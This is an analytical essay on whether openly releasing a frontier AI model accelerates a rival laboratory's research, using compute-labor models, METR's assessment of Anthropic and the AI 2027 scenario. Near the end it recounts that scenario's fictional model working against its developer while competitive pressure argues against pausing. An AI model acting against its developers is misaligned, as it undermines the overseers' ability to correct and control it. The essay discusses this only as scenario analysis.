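Researchers can copy an AI system quickly even before its developer publishes the details. A small academic team knew the broad outline of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, but not its exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. Within seven months, the team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80% on a measure of structural accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI roughly estimates that RoseTTAFold took half as much computation as AlphaFold 2.

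Within months of OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories had produced their own. DeepSeek's R1 may have taken only a tenth of o1's training compute, although Epoch AI calls its figure for o1 a guess. Knowing that something can be done helps a laboratory choose which experiments to run.

Neither case involved an open release by the company that made the breakthrough, so the estimate of what the rival would have had anyway should include this kind of insight.

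Copying also does poorly on Epoch AI's test. Epoch AI heard informally that Anthropic had reproduced reasoning models about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. If so, a lab with plenty of chips copied the idea far faster than labs with few. Copying itself takes chips, because the rival has to find out which details matter and then train a new model. Epoch AI supposes that the training run alone might take three months, during which the leader keeps improving.

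Economists find that companies benefit from each other's research. In one study that Epoch AI cites, a company's market value rose by 2 to 3% when other companies working on similar technology raised their research spending by 10%. A benefit of that size seems unlikely to make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

Epoch AI thinks training on a stronger model's outputs is the only route that clearly helps a laboratory with few chips more than one with many. It guesses, with low confidence, that this narrows the gap several-fold without closing it.

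### What weights reveal and what reports reveal

An outsider could learn about DeepSeek's two methods in different ways. MLA is part of the model's architecture, which any usable release reveals because nobody can run the model without it. Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compares ten architectures from just two months of open releases.

GRPO is a training procedure, so the finished model file doesn't describe it. Other laboratories could use it because DeepSeek explained it in writing. A rival would also depend on the developer's written explanations for most of what it would like to know, such as how the developer filtered its data, which practice tasks it used for reinforcement learning, and what it tried that failed. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe. Lambert notes that Nvidia shares more than most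 developers, publishing much of the data for its Nemotron models, though not all.

A company that kept its weights private but published a full account of its training could give away more insight than one that released the weights without explanation. Someone judging a release should separately assess what a competent laboratory would learn from the technical report that it could not work out from the weights or earlier papers.

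The leader can read all of this too. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from the commission that advises the US Congress on China, reports that most Chinese laboratories publish their models' code and weights, and that some of their advances in architecture and training are now industry standards. When DeepSeek publishes a method that saves compute, an American company can apply it to ten times as many chips. Researchers also move between laboratories in both directions and take what they know with them.

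The leader's own release is the only case in which every rival can learn about the design from the weights while the leader learns nothing new. How much the rivals gain depends on what they have already worked out or heard. If the leader's methods leak as readily as Greenblatt believes, the weights would mostly confirm what the rivals suspected, though even that could save them some experiments.

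Insight also enters the estimate differently from labor, because extra labor makes the rival's methods improve faster for as long as the model is running, while a new design improves them once. Suppose the weights reveal a design that cuts the compute needed for training by a fifth, and the rival would otherwise have discovered or copied it six months later. The release then gives the rival six months of training with less compute, starting with the next model it trains. If the leader had planned to describe the design in a paper the following month, the release would bring the saving forward by only one month.

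## Checking the estimate against laboratories that already use AI

The leading laboratories have used models to do research for most of 2026, and these models are stronger than any a rival can download. If AI labor speeds up research, these laboratories should be progressing faster by now.

The laboratories publish three kinds of relevant figures, which people often confuse. The first is output per person, which is how much code each employee writes or how many experiments each runs. The second is the share of work that models do instead of people. The third is the speed of capability progress, which is how fast a laboratory's models improve, and only this is a direct test of the estimate.

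The three can differ widely. In the earlier example, engineering fills 45% of staff hours. If AI did all of it instantly, AI would write 100% of the code, and code per person could grow without limit. But the other 55% of the work would take as long as before, so the staff could do at most 1 ÷ 0.55 = 1.8 times as much research. With experiment compute unchanged and an elasticity of substitution of 0.83, research effort would rise to 1.34 times its previous level. If half of all progress comes from better methods and half from training with more compute, the models would improve only 1.17 times as fast.

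### Code, surveys and automation at Anthropic

Anthropic has published the most about its use of AI. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and by May Claude was writing more than 80% of that code. In the third quarter the multiple was over 45, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), which draws on the company's securities filing. The two multiples may be based on different ways of counting code. Anthropic's models certainly didn't start improving five times faster between the spring and the summer, even though the reported multiple rose more than fivefold.

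Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, an engineer who used to spend half the day coding can at most double the amount of code they produce, however fast coding becomes, though he notes that some colleagues disagree. Unless the rest of their work has sped up as well, an eightfold rise suggests that engineers now produce a lot of code that they would once have considered not worth the time.

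Some of the extra code is useful. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic cites this as work that wouldn't otherwise have been done, so it doesn't mean the next model will arrive four years sooner.

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without AI. It told them to count only projects they would have worked on anyway, which excludes extra work. The median answer was about 4x. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, since many people probably didn't think hard about the question. METR (2026) found that a separate staff survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, provided little evidence because of its sample size, coarse questions and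 framing, and because people answer such questions badly even when they try.

Experiments, by contrast, can understate how much AI helps. In METR's (2026) study of software developers, 30% to 50% of them said they were withholding some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The study therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR considers its result a likely lower bound.

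Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had led 26% of its research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic's own models did the rating. If people had spent no time on that 26%, and AI had not helped with the rest, they could have done 1.35 times as much research. The staff's answer of 4x can be right only if AI also helps a great deal with the work people still lead.

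### Whether progress itself has sped up

The best evidence on the speed of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks on the assessment. The team examined benchmark results for released and unreleased models and records of training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It measured progress mainly with an internal version of Epoch AI's capability index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on this index about twice as fast as before.

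METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

Lorica notes that the twofold figure ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x if the analysis includes other companies' models. The figure also comes largely from tasks with clear answers. AP (2026) reported the broader claim that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

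Readers can't check much of the reasoning either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Someone judging a release would most want to read that analysis. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But experiment compute is separate from training compute, and faster growth in experiment compute could also have sped up progress. METR may have addressed this in the redacted passages.

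Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers." The company, which has perhaps the most experience with AI-assisted research, evidently thinks that describing how the work is going could help its competitors. That supports counting insight separately from labor when judging a release.

Outsiders had seen much less evidence of acceleration. In August 2026, Epoch AI found no recent acceleration. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a steady pace apart from one jump at Mythos Preview. An unusually large model could cause such a jump without any change in the speed of research. The unreleased models make this explanation hard to defend, so Epoch AI and METR may both have been right about the data they had.

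An industry-wide trend can also accelerate when no company does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of the change happened because Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year, became a larger part of the total. An index that follows the best model from any company can likewise speed up when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

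Anthropic's own account changed over the same months. In its August risk report, the company judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By November Anthropic was telling investors that it might "imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration.

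### How the AI Futures Project reached 1.7x

On November 10 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published an estimate that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) derives the figure from METR's report, which put the total acceleration at about 2x and attributed about 80% of it to AI. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Because the estimate was calculated from METR's finding, it shouldn't count as a second piece of evidence.

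The group then ran its existing forecasting model and kept only the simulated histories in which AI was speeding up progress by about that much in November 2026. Even under the model's most aggressive assumptions, the chance of such a speed-up had been less than 4%. In the remaining histories, the median arrival date for an AI better than the best human researchers was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

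Such a large revision could mean that the world changed quickly or that the model was poor. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) extrapolated the growing help that AI gives programmers and reported in August that their forecasts had hardly moved. Three months later they were still unsure why their model had failed to predict METR's result.

In the November update, Lifland and colleagues also ran their model with a speed-up from AI of only 1.2x in May 2026, and this smaller figure matters more for a release decision. The best open models in late 2026 are about three to six months behind the best public closed ones, and companies use their models internally before selling them. An open model downloaded in November is thus roughly comparable to what Anthropic's staff had in May or earlier. If that model made Anthropic's progress 1.2 times as fast, with all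 of Anthropic's chips, a rival shouldn't expect 1.7x from it, though it might if Anthropic released the model it uses now.

### What a doubling implies about compute

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backward from METR's result to the amount of research labor behind it. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

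If training compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total pace of progress. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain. If labor and experiment compute matter equally and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, labor must rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Ideas also get harder to find as research goes faster, so Cotra suggests Anthropic may now need about 10 times the labor to keep up the pace. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

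The agreement between 10x and 12x is less impressive than it looks. The first figure is very uncertain, as Cotra says, and the second comes from the kind of self-report that tends to run high. The calculation also assumes an elasticity of 1, which is the very thing in dispute. Repeating its middle step with the other elasticities, and again giving labor and compute equal weight, shows which of them could fit:

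| Elasticity | Labor needed for methods to improve 2x as fast | Labor needed for 3x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Impossible (ceiling 1.19x) | Impossible |
| 0.71 | 5.2x | 22x |
| 0.83 | 4.5x | 12x |
| 1 | 4x | 9x |
| 2 | 3.3x | 6.1x |

If METR is right, a severe compute bottleneck is very hard to defend, because at an elasticity of 0.2 no amount of labor could have doubled the pace. The evidence does little to distinguish between the other rows, since a staff estimate anywhere between 4x and 12x fits most of them.

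Compute could still be a severe bottleneck if Anthropic has increased its experiment compute faster than before, or if AI has made each chip do more. Faster kernels and better-designed experiments both act like additional compute. A model that got 20% more experiments out of the same chips would raise research effort by 8% even at an elasticity of 0.2, and the rival would get this benefit too.

The rest of Anthropic's gain wouldn't carry over as easily to the rival. When the elasticity is below 1, extra labor helps most where compute is plentiful. Suppose the rival has a tenth as much experiment compute per researcher as the leader, and both get ten times the labor. At an elasticity of 0.83, the leader's research effort rises 2.8x and the rival's 2.2x. At 0.71, the figure from manufacturing, the leader's rises 2.4x and the rival's 1.6x. Applying Anthropic's speed-up directly to a rival short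 of chips therefore assumes an elasticity of at least 1.

### Google DeepMind's steady pace

By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and DeepMind attributed this to more compute and organizational investment.

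This looks like a strong compute bottleneck, where labor became abundant but progress still depended on chips. But DeepMind also reported that about 88% of code changes needed a person to steer or contribute. If AI did the other 12% without human labor and gave no help with the rest, labor would grow by a factor of only 1.14. Research effort would then rise by about 6% at any elasticity in the table, which is too little to notice on a capability index. AI does help with the other 88%, so the true gain in labor is larger, but DeepMind may still not have gained enough labor for a bottleneck to show.

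The company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic in an interview published on November 29. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug their successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Such help can be a major factor in progress without making it faster than before, and a faster launch schedule may reflect commercial decisions as much as research. According to FutureSearch, the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists DeepMind's thresholds for automating and for accelerating machine-learning research as not reached. The measured index deserves more weight than the interview, though a real change between October and late November is possible.

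DeepMind and Anthropic both have plenty of chips, so a chip shortage can't explain the difference between them. They use different models and define their indexes differently, and METR has examined only Anthropic.

### Laboratories with few chips

The most relevant evidence would come from laboratories that are short of chips but have strong models of their own, such as Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu, but little of it is public. Moonshot says an early version of Kimi K3 did most of the team's kernel work late in K3's development. That describes the share of work in one kind of engineering, not whether K3 arrived any sooner.

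Chan and colleagues list measurements that would help, including the number of researchers, how they spend their time, how a company divides its compute, and how much of the research budget goes to capital instead of people. They think outsiders could estimate staff numbers and compute use from public sources. MiniMax and Zhipu are the easiest companies to start with because their stock-market filings include some figures, but these stop in 2025, before models as capable as K3 existed. Comparable figures for 2026, along with staff numbers, would show whether the companies had since hired fewer people or bought more chip time. Data on how they used their clusters would also be needed to find out whether they had moved chips from experiments to running AI researchers.

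The gap between open and closed models is some indirect evidence, because most of the best open models come from Chinese laboratories that are short of chips. Epoch AI measured this gap at three or four months. If it has stayed there while the leaders' public models have been improving faster, the Chinese laboratories must have sped up by nearly as much. The gap would have grown steadily if they had kept to their old pace.

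AI labor is one possible reason for this, but the laboratories may also have obtained more chips, or learned more from the leaders' papers and model outputs. Progress in public closed models may also not have sped up much, as Epoch AI's August finding suggests, which would leave less to explain. Telling these explanations apart would require records from inside a Chinese laboratory, like those Anthropic showed METR, and such a laboratory would have the same reason as Anthropic to keep them private.

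### What researchers describe as limits

Interviews can cover things that a capability index leaves out, such as what delays people's work. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Compute came up as a possible limit on automated research in 11 of the interviews, and data in five. Some of these 11 researchers saw the compute shortage as an engineering problem that the industry would solve by building more, and others saw it as a physical barrier to explosive growth.

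The interviewers asked open questions, so these counts may leave out people who thought compute was important but didn't mention it. The interviewers invited 182 researchers, and about one in seven agreed to take part. They found ten of the 25 participants through their own contacts and earlier participants' recommendations, and others through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, so people who take the subject seriously were more likely to be included. Only seven worked at frontier companies at the time, and the interviews took place just before the acceleration that METR measured.

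Fifteen participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since models can already produce any number of ideas. Consistent with this, when Anthropic repeated its next-step test on 127 moments when the researcher's own choice had been strong, the judge preferred a model's suggestion only about 20% of the time. Anthropic's staff have also run into limits besides chips. Human code review has become a bottleneck, and people now have far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue.

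In ten of the interviews, researchers described a trade-off between using chips to serve customers and using them for a company's own research. One guessed that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries. If so, even expensive chip time would be a bargain for a rival, provided the model could do the work. In 12 interviews, participants expected companies to keep such models private because releasing them could speed up competitors. These were predictions about how companies would behave, but many people close to the work evidently find that effect plausible.

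The study offers little evidence about laboratories like Moonshot, because its definition of a frontier company covers only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A professor from China described Chinese AI companies as "very application oriented", which, if true, would make them slower to give scarce chips to automated research, but this is one person's impression from 2025. The academics in the sample know more than the company researchers about working with little compute, and they saw more obstacles. But they also described a professional culture that rewards skepticism, so their doubts may not come from a shortage of chips.

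In 2024 Owen interviewed eight researchers for Epoch AI about the tasks in AI research and when models might do them. Those interviews are now mostly of historical interest because they took place before coding agents could do much of the work. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a more recent workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It describes AI systems as increasingly integral to research at the leading companies, which some observers take as a sign that full automation is coming.

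The same few people also keep appearing in this debate. Greenblatt co-wrote the workshop report and, according to Mowshowitz, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026 before METR's assessment. Greenblatt then helped Cotra with the modeling for the essay on METR's result, and Lifland and Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project commented on it. They are well informed and have changed their minds in public, but their agreement that research is accelerating comes largely from one assessment of one company.

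## Whether the rival gains on the leader

A rival can double its pace and still fall further behind, because the leader also runs AI researchers and has more chips to run them on. The counterfactual gain compares the rival's progress with the progress it would have made without the release. Judging the race also requires comparing the rival with the leader, before and after the release.

### Adding a leader to the example

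Suppose the leader has ten times the rival's chips and the same number of human researchers. As before, labor and compute have equal weight, the elasticity of substitution is 0.83, and each lab divides its chips optimally between experiments and running the model. Before anyone uses AI, the rival's research effort is 1 and the leader's is 2.8. The leader's effort is well short of 10 because the same number of people have to think of uses for ten times as many chips.

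If only the leader automates, its effort rises from 2.8 to 18.7 times the rival's. If the rival gets the same model, its own effort rises by a factor of 1.95, which reduces the gap to 9.6 times. The release therefore helps the rival, but leaves it further behind than it was before either laboratory had AI researchers.

The leader gains more from automation because it was short of labor, and it can now make labor out of chips. In this example, the model does as much work on a twentieth of the rival's chips as the rival's whole human staff. Each staff is thus worth an extra 0.05 on a scale where the rival's chips count as 1. The rival has 1.05 in total and the leader 10.05, which is 9.6 times as much. Both divide their resources in the same proportions, so the leader also gets 9.6 times the research effort, whatever the elasticity:

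| Elasticity | Leader's effort ÷ rival's, before automation | Only the leader automates | Both run the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 10.7 | 9.6 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 18.7 | 9.6 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 52.8 | 9.6 |

If the model can do all of the research, the elasticity has no effect on the final ratio, although it matters most for how much the rival speeds up. The leader pulls ahead even when compute is a severe bottleneck. At an elasticity of 0.2, the two laboratories start almost level because the leader has too few people to use its extra chips, and automation removes that handicap.

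Human talent may have kept rivals even closer than the middle row suggests. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) cites interviews in which AI researchers estimated that they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. That implies that, before automation, a leader with ten times the compute would progress about 1.7 times as fast as its rival. The estimate is a guess, since most of the researchers had never been in that situation, but it fits the small gap between laboratories with very different budgets.

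### Other leaders and other rivals

The ratio of 9.6 depends on several assumptions that are easy to change. The elasticity stays at 0.83 in each of these cases:

| Case | Leader's effort | Rival's effort | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both run the same model | 18.7 | 1.95 | 9.6 |
| The leader has a private model that supplies twice the labor per chip | 24.0 | 1.95 | 12.3 |
| The leader gives half its chips to customers | 9.4 | 1.95 | 4.8 |
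| The rival has four times the staff | 18.7 | 2.23 | 8.4 |
| Five such rivals pool their chips and staff | 18.7 | 9.8 | 1.9 |
| People still have to do 40% of the research | 4.8 | 1.48 | 3.2 |

A private model that only supplies more labor helps the leader less than one might expect, because the leader is no longer short of labor. It loses much more by using chips to serve customers. But the rival has customers too, and if it also used half its chips to serve them, the ratio would return to about 9. Customers also pay for the leader's next chips, so serving them this year may give it a larger cluster next year. The research organization RAND describes a "decisive economic advantage", in which capabilities, deployment and reinvestment reinforce one another until followers can no longer catch up.

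Extra human researchers lose most of their value after automation. Quadrupling the rival's staff would raise its effort by 91% before automation but by only 14% afterward. Pooling chips would help far more than hiring. A government that merged five such laboratories would cut the leader's advantage to 1.9 times, a much bigger change than the release makes.

The last row, where people still have to do 40% of the research, is the closest to today's open models. The leader can't use unlimited AI labor in this case, so automation widens the gap only from 2.8 to 4.8 times if the rival has no AI. Giving the rival the model narrows it to 3.2 times. Human talent also still matters, since a rival with four times the staff would be only 2.1 times behind.

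Real rivals already have some AI, which the counterfactual gain took into account. Suppose the rival's present model leaves 40% of the research to people and supplies half as much labor per chip as the leader's private model, which leaves 22% to people. The leader's research effort is then 4.6 times the rival's. If the leader publishes its model, the ratio falls to 3.7. The release leaves the rival closer to the leader than it would otherwise be, but the rival still does much less research every month.

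### Why a lead in chips might compound

Anthropic argued in its May 2026 paper on competition with China that a company with more chips can run more experiments, find more ways to use chips efficiently, and build better models that then help with the next round of research. Anthropic concluded that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage" and said the US might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stopped Chinese laboratories from accessing American chips and models.

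The mechanism is plausible, and the example reproduces its first step. But the paper also warns that China could approach parity by 2028, partly because Chinese laboratories keep using American models in their own research. This access would hardly matter if progress depended only on chips, so the two claims are consistent only if access to a model makes up for a useful part of the progress lost to a chip shortage. The example shows roughly the same thing. The paper is therefore as much an argument against releasing a strong American model as it is for export controls.

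Anthropic sells access to closed models, and most of what it asks for would hinder its competitors. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding objected that Anthropic's paper describes only two futures and assumes everything will be decided within a short window. Ding's own research suggests that general-purpose technologies take decades to change economies and armies. This is a good reason to doubt that a lead of a few months in models would settle a contest between countries. It is weaker evidence about whether the lead itself would grow, and one reader complained that Ding had mostly dismissed the possibility of AI improving AI.

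Epoch AI, which has less at stake commercially, reached a similar view in its April essay on laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' compute. It warned that leading companies can run more copies of the best models on their own research, which could widen the capability gap even if the chip gap stayed the same. At the time, Epoch thought these gains were perhaps noticeable but far from decisive. METR's October finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled makes the warning more urgent.

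The strongest version of this argument comes from the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, which defends the group's forecast that China would stay three to six months behind through 2028. The group considered a case where AI increased the supply of research talent a thousandfold, with every AI worker as good as the best human researchers. In its model, progress became only 25 times faster, because researchers still had to wait for experiments. At that rate, the group argued, a Chinese advantage of two to four times in human talent would make little difference. The fourfold staff case in the table also suggests this.

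But by the essay's own figures, the gap between projects is much smaller than the gap between countries. The group estimated that the US had 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China 15%. It assumed that China would combine 10% of the world total in one national project, while the leading American company had 15 to 20%. A leader with only twice the chips would do about twice the research once both ran the same model. The argument therefore applies much more strongly to Moonshot than to a merged Chinese project.

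Evidence from finished models supports the emphasis on chips, but only for the best models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) relates the benchmark scores of 809 models to their training compute, release dates and developers. Training compute accounted for 80 to 90% of the performance of the best models. Over the period studied, shared improvements in methods made a given amount of compute 7.5 times as effective, while the training compute of the top models grew about 5,000-fold.

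The data, which end in March 2025, show that a rival with excellent methods and few chips would have had trouble producing the best model. For that to change, AI systems doing research would have to improve methods much faster than people did. The data cover only final training runs, so they can't show whether a developer with more experiment compute finds better methods.

### Why a follower might close the gap

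A follower needs less compute to reach a given level than the leader did. Mertens and colleagues also measured how much training compute a developer needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score, and found that among major developers it fell 50-fold over about two years. A rival with a tenth of the leader's chips could therefore reach the leader's old level after a delay, even though it couldn't match the leader's newest model.

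The rival also gains chips during the delay. In the scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a laboratory that starts a year late can repeat the original research path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, because its compute has quadrupled in the meantime. A Chinese laboratory under export controls may need longer to achieve the same growth.

Followers also seem to focus on their weaknesses. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) reports that 10 of 12 developers improved most in the categories where they had been furthest behind the best models. Some of this is expected, since a low score leaves more room to improve. A rival that used a released model to fix its worst weaknesses could appear to be catching up quickly, even while the leader moved on to harder problems.

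Parker Whitfill, who worked on the estimates from four laboratories, has suggested that a follower could overtake the leader. If OpenAI paid to develop GPT-6, GPT-7 and GPT-8, each helping to build the next, a competitor that got hold of GPT-8 could use it to build GPT-9 without having paid for the earlier steps. People replied that leading companies would probably keep their best models for internal use, although somebody might steal the weights.

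An open release of the leader's best model would remove the first obstacle, but the competitor would still need enough chips to build GPT-9 before the leader did. In the example, the two would start level, but the leader would then do 9.6 times as much research as the competitor. Whitfill's argument is much stronger if the follower has nearly as many chips as the leader, or if the leader stops.

Diminishing returns also limit how far the leader can pull away. Suppose again that a given amount of effort always adds the same amount of efficiency, and that the rival's methods would have tripled in efficiency in a year without AI. If both start from the same methods, the leader's methods become about 38 times as efficient in a year and the rival's about 5 times. At the old rate of tripling each year, those gains would have taken 3.3 and 1.4 years. The leader therefore makes 2.3 times as much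 progress as the rival with 9.6 times as much effort.

If both carried on like this, the ratio between their methods would level off at 9.6, or a little over two years' worth of progress at the old rate. The calculation leaves out the extra labor that better methods make possible. Forethought estimates about a 60% chance that progress would keep accelerating, at least for a while, once AI had fully automated AI research. In that case the leader would keep pulling away until methods approached some limit on how efficient AI can be. The rival could eventually approach the same limit, but perhaps too late to matter.

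### Methods that leak

So far each laboratory has had to make its own discoveries. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that also learns from the leader:

follower's progress per month = its own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second part is diffusion, the spread of methods from the leader by any route. Gan sets the diffusion rate, δ, at about 0.11, so the follower closes roughly 11% of the gap each month by learning what the leader has done. At first, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress. As the follower gets closer, it has less left to copy, and its own research supplies a larger share.

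Because most of the rival's progress comes from diffusion, its overall progress would at first rise by only 18% if AI labor made its own research 1.95 times as productive. Hjalmar Wijk, who works on threat models at METR, has made a similar point about laboratories behind the frontier. Suppose a company makes only 30% of its own algorithmic progress and gets the rest from other laboratories and academics. If it alone automates its research, and its own part goes 15 times as fast, its total progress goes 0.7 + 0.3 × 15 = 5.2 times as fast. If its own part goes 1.95 times as fast, the total goes less than 1.3 times as fast. Wijk thought this might make a big difference to how much a lagging laboratory could gain from stolen weights.

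An open release differs from theft because it also gives the model to the outsiders whose work the rival copies. If Z.ai, DeepSeek and university researchers all worked faster with the same model and continued to publish, Moonshot would get their improvements as well as its own, though so would the leader. The rival could also learn less from the leader if companies became more secretive about their methods. It would then depend more on its own research, so a released model would help it more.

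The leader might stop if it became worried about its own models or if governments required a pause. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind would then take 12 months to catch up, because diffusion fades as the gap closes. If the follower's own research became 1.95 times as productive at the start, the same equation gives just under nine months. It gives about 11 months with the 25% gain from the earlier example of a rival that already has a weaker open model.

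Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from judgments by the AI Futures Project, and the 81% follows from them, so none of these figures describes a real laboratory. The conclusion that a release shortens the time a leader can safely stop is more reliable, and it holds even if the rival could never overtake a leader working at full speed. More chips for the rival would shorten that time further. In Gan's model, a follower with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up.

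### The stolen model in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes almost exactly this situation. Its fictional American leader is OpenBrain, and the Chinese rival is DeepCent. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind, and China's government begins to merge the country's AI projects around DeepCent. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, a model that triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress.

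In the AI 2027 scenario, DeepCent is using Agent-2 by August and has trained it further. DeepCent has 10% of the world's AI compute and OpenBrain has 20%. AI makes research ten times as fast at DeepCent and 25 times as fast at OpenBrain, which by then has a better model. DeepCent is progressing at half of OpenBrain's pace, "mainly due to the compute deficit", and AI 2027 predicts that the gap will widen. The example gives nearly the same answer for a leader with twice the chips, but this is partly because the example and the scenario both assume that AI labor comes from chips.

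DeepCent is by then two months behind OpenBrain, compared with six before the theft, but it has fallen further behind in ability because each month now brings more progress. In early 2026 OpenBrain's algorithms were improving 1.5 times as fast as they would have without AI, so a six-month lag was worth about nine months of human-only progress. By June 2027 they are improving ten times as fast, so a two-month lag is worth 20 months. Measuring the gap between open and closed models in months could be misleading in the same way if progress speeds up.

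Without the theft, DeepCent would be even further behind. DeepCent also improves on the stolen model, although Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, later wrote in the Astral Codex Ten essay that holders of open weights cannot do this. Russia also steals algorithmic secrets in the scenario but gains little from them because it has no serious AI project of its own.

All of this is informed guesswork by people who expected very fast progress. It describes how they think the mechanism works, but it isn't evidence that it does work that way. A later scenario from the same group, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, again has DeepCent steal Agent-2 while more than six months behind. Because the two scenarios share this assumption, they don't confirm each other.

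Neither theft is an open release, and Andrew Dickson complained that the scenario leaves out open models in *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models … Don't Include Open Source AI*. Dickson asked why a model that frightens everyone in the story in 2027 should stop mattering in 2028, when open models a year behind the frontier would have the same abilities. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers, replied that a small laboratory might well publish an equivalent of the February 2027 model in 2028, but that by then the leaders would have large numbers of superintelligent AIs that could find and stop anyone who misused it. He wrote that a year's lag during such rapid progress "is so long that it means irrelevance", but added that he was not confident.

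When Dickson asked for evidence, Kokotajlo said the answer depended on how fast AI improves once it does its own research, and pointed to the forecasts behind the scenario. So the reply can't reassure anyone who expects slower progress. It also assumes that the leader's AIs do what their owners want and that governments let them act against the danger in time.

### Dangerous without catching up

Dickson's question still matters even if the leader keeps pulling away. Once a model is capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, it is dangerous even if someone else has a better one. In the earlier example, the release lets the rival reach every later milestone about three and a half weeks sooner, including any dangerous abilities, however fast the leader is moving.

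The leader's head start still has some value for defenders. Alexander expects closed models to stay about six months ahead of open ones, which would give defenders time to find out what the next open models will be able to do and prepare for it. This works only if the leader keeps its best model private, because otherwise defenders and attackers would get it on the same day.

A smaller lead can also make the leader less willing to pause. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that its newest model is working against the company and asks to stop using it. Others reply that DeepCent is only two months behind and that a pause could give China the lead. DeepCent hasn't caught up and may never do so at its present pace, but it is close enough to make stopping look too risky.

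## Deciding whether to release, and what the rules cover

A developer that holds a model back can still publish it next year, but it can't take back a model once it's published. This matters more because estimates of how much a release would speed up a rival are imprecise. In the earlier examples, downloading the same model put a rival's methods anywhere from five weeks to a year and a half ahead of where they would have been, depending on an elasticity that nobody has measured well.

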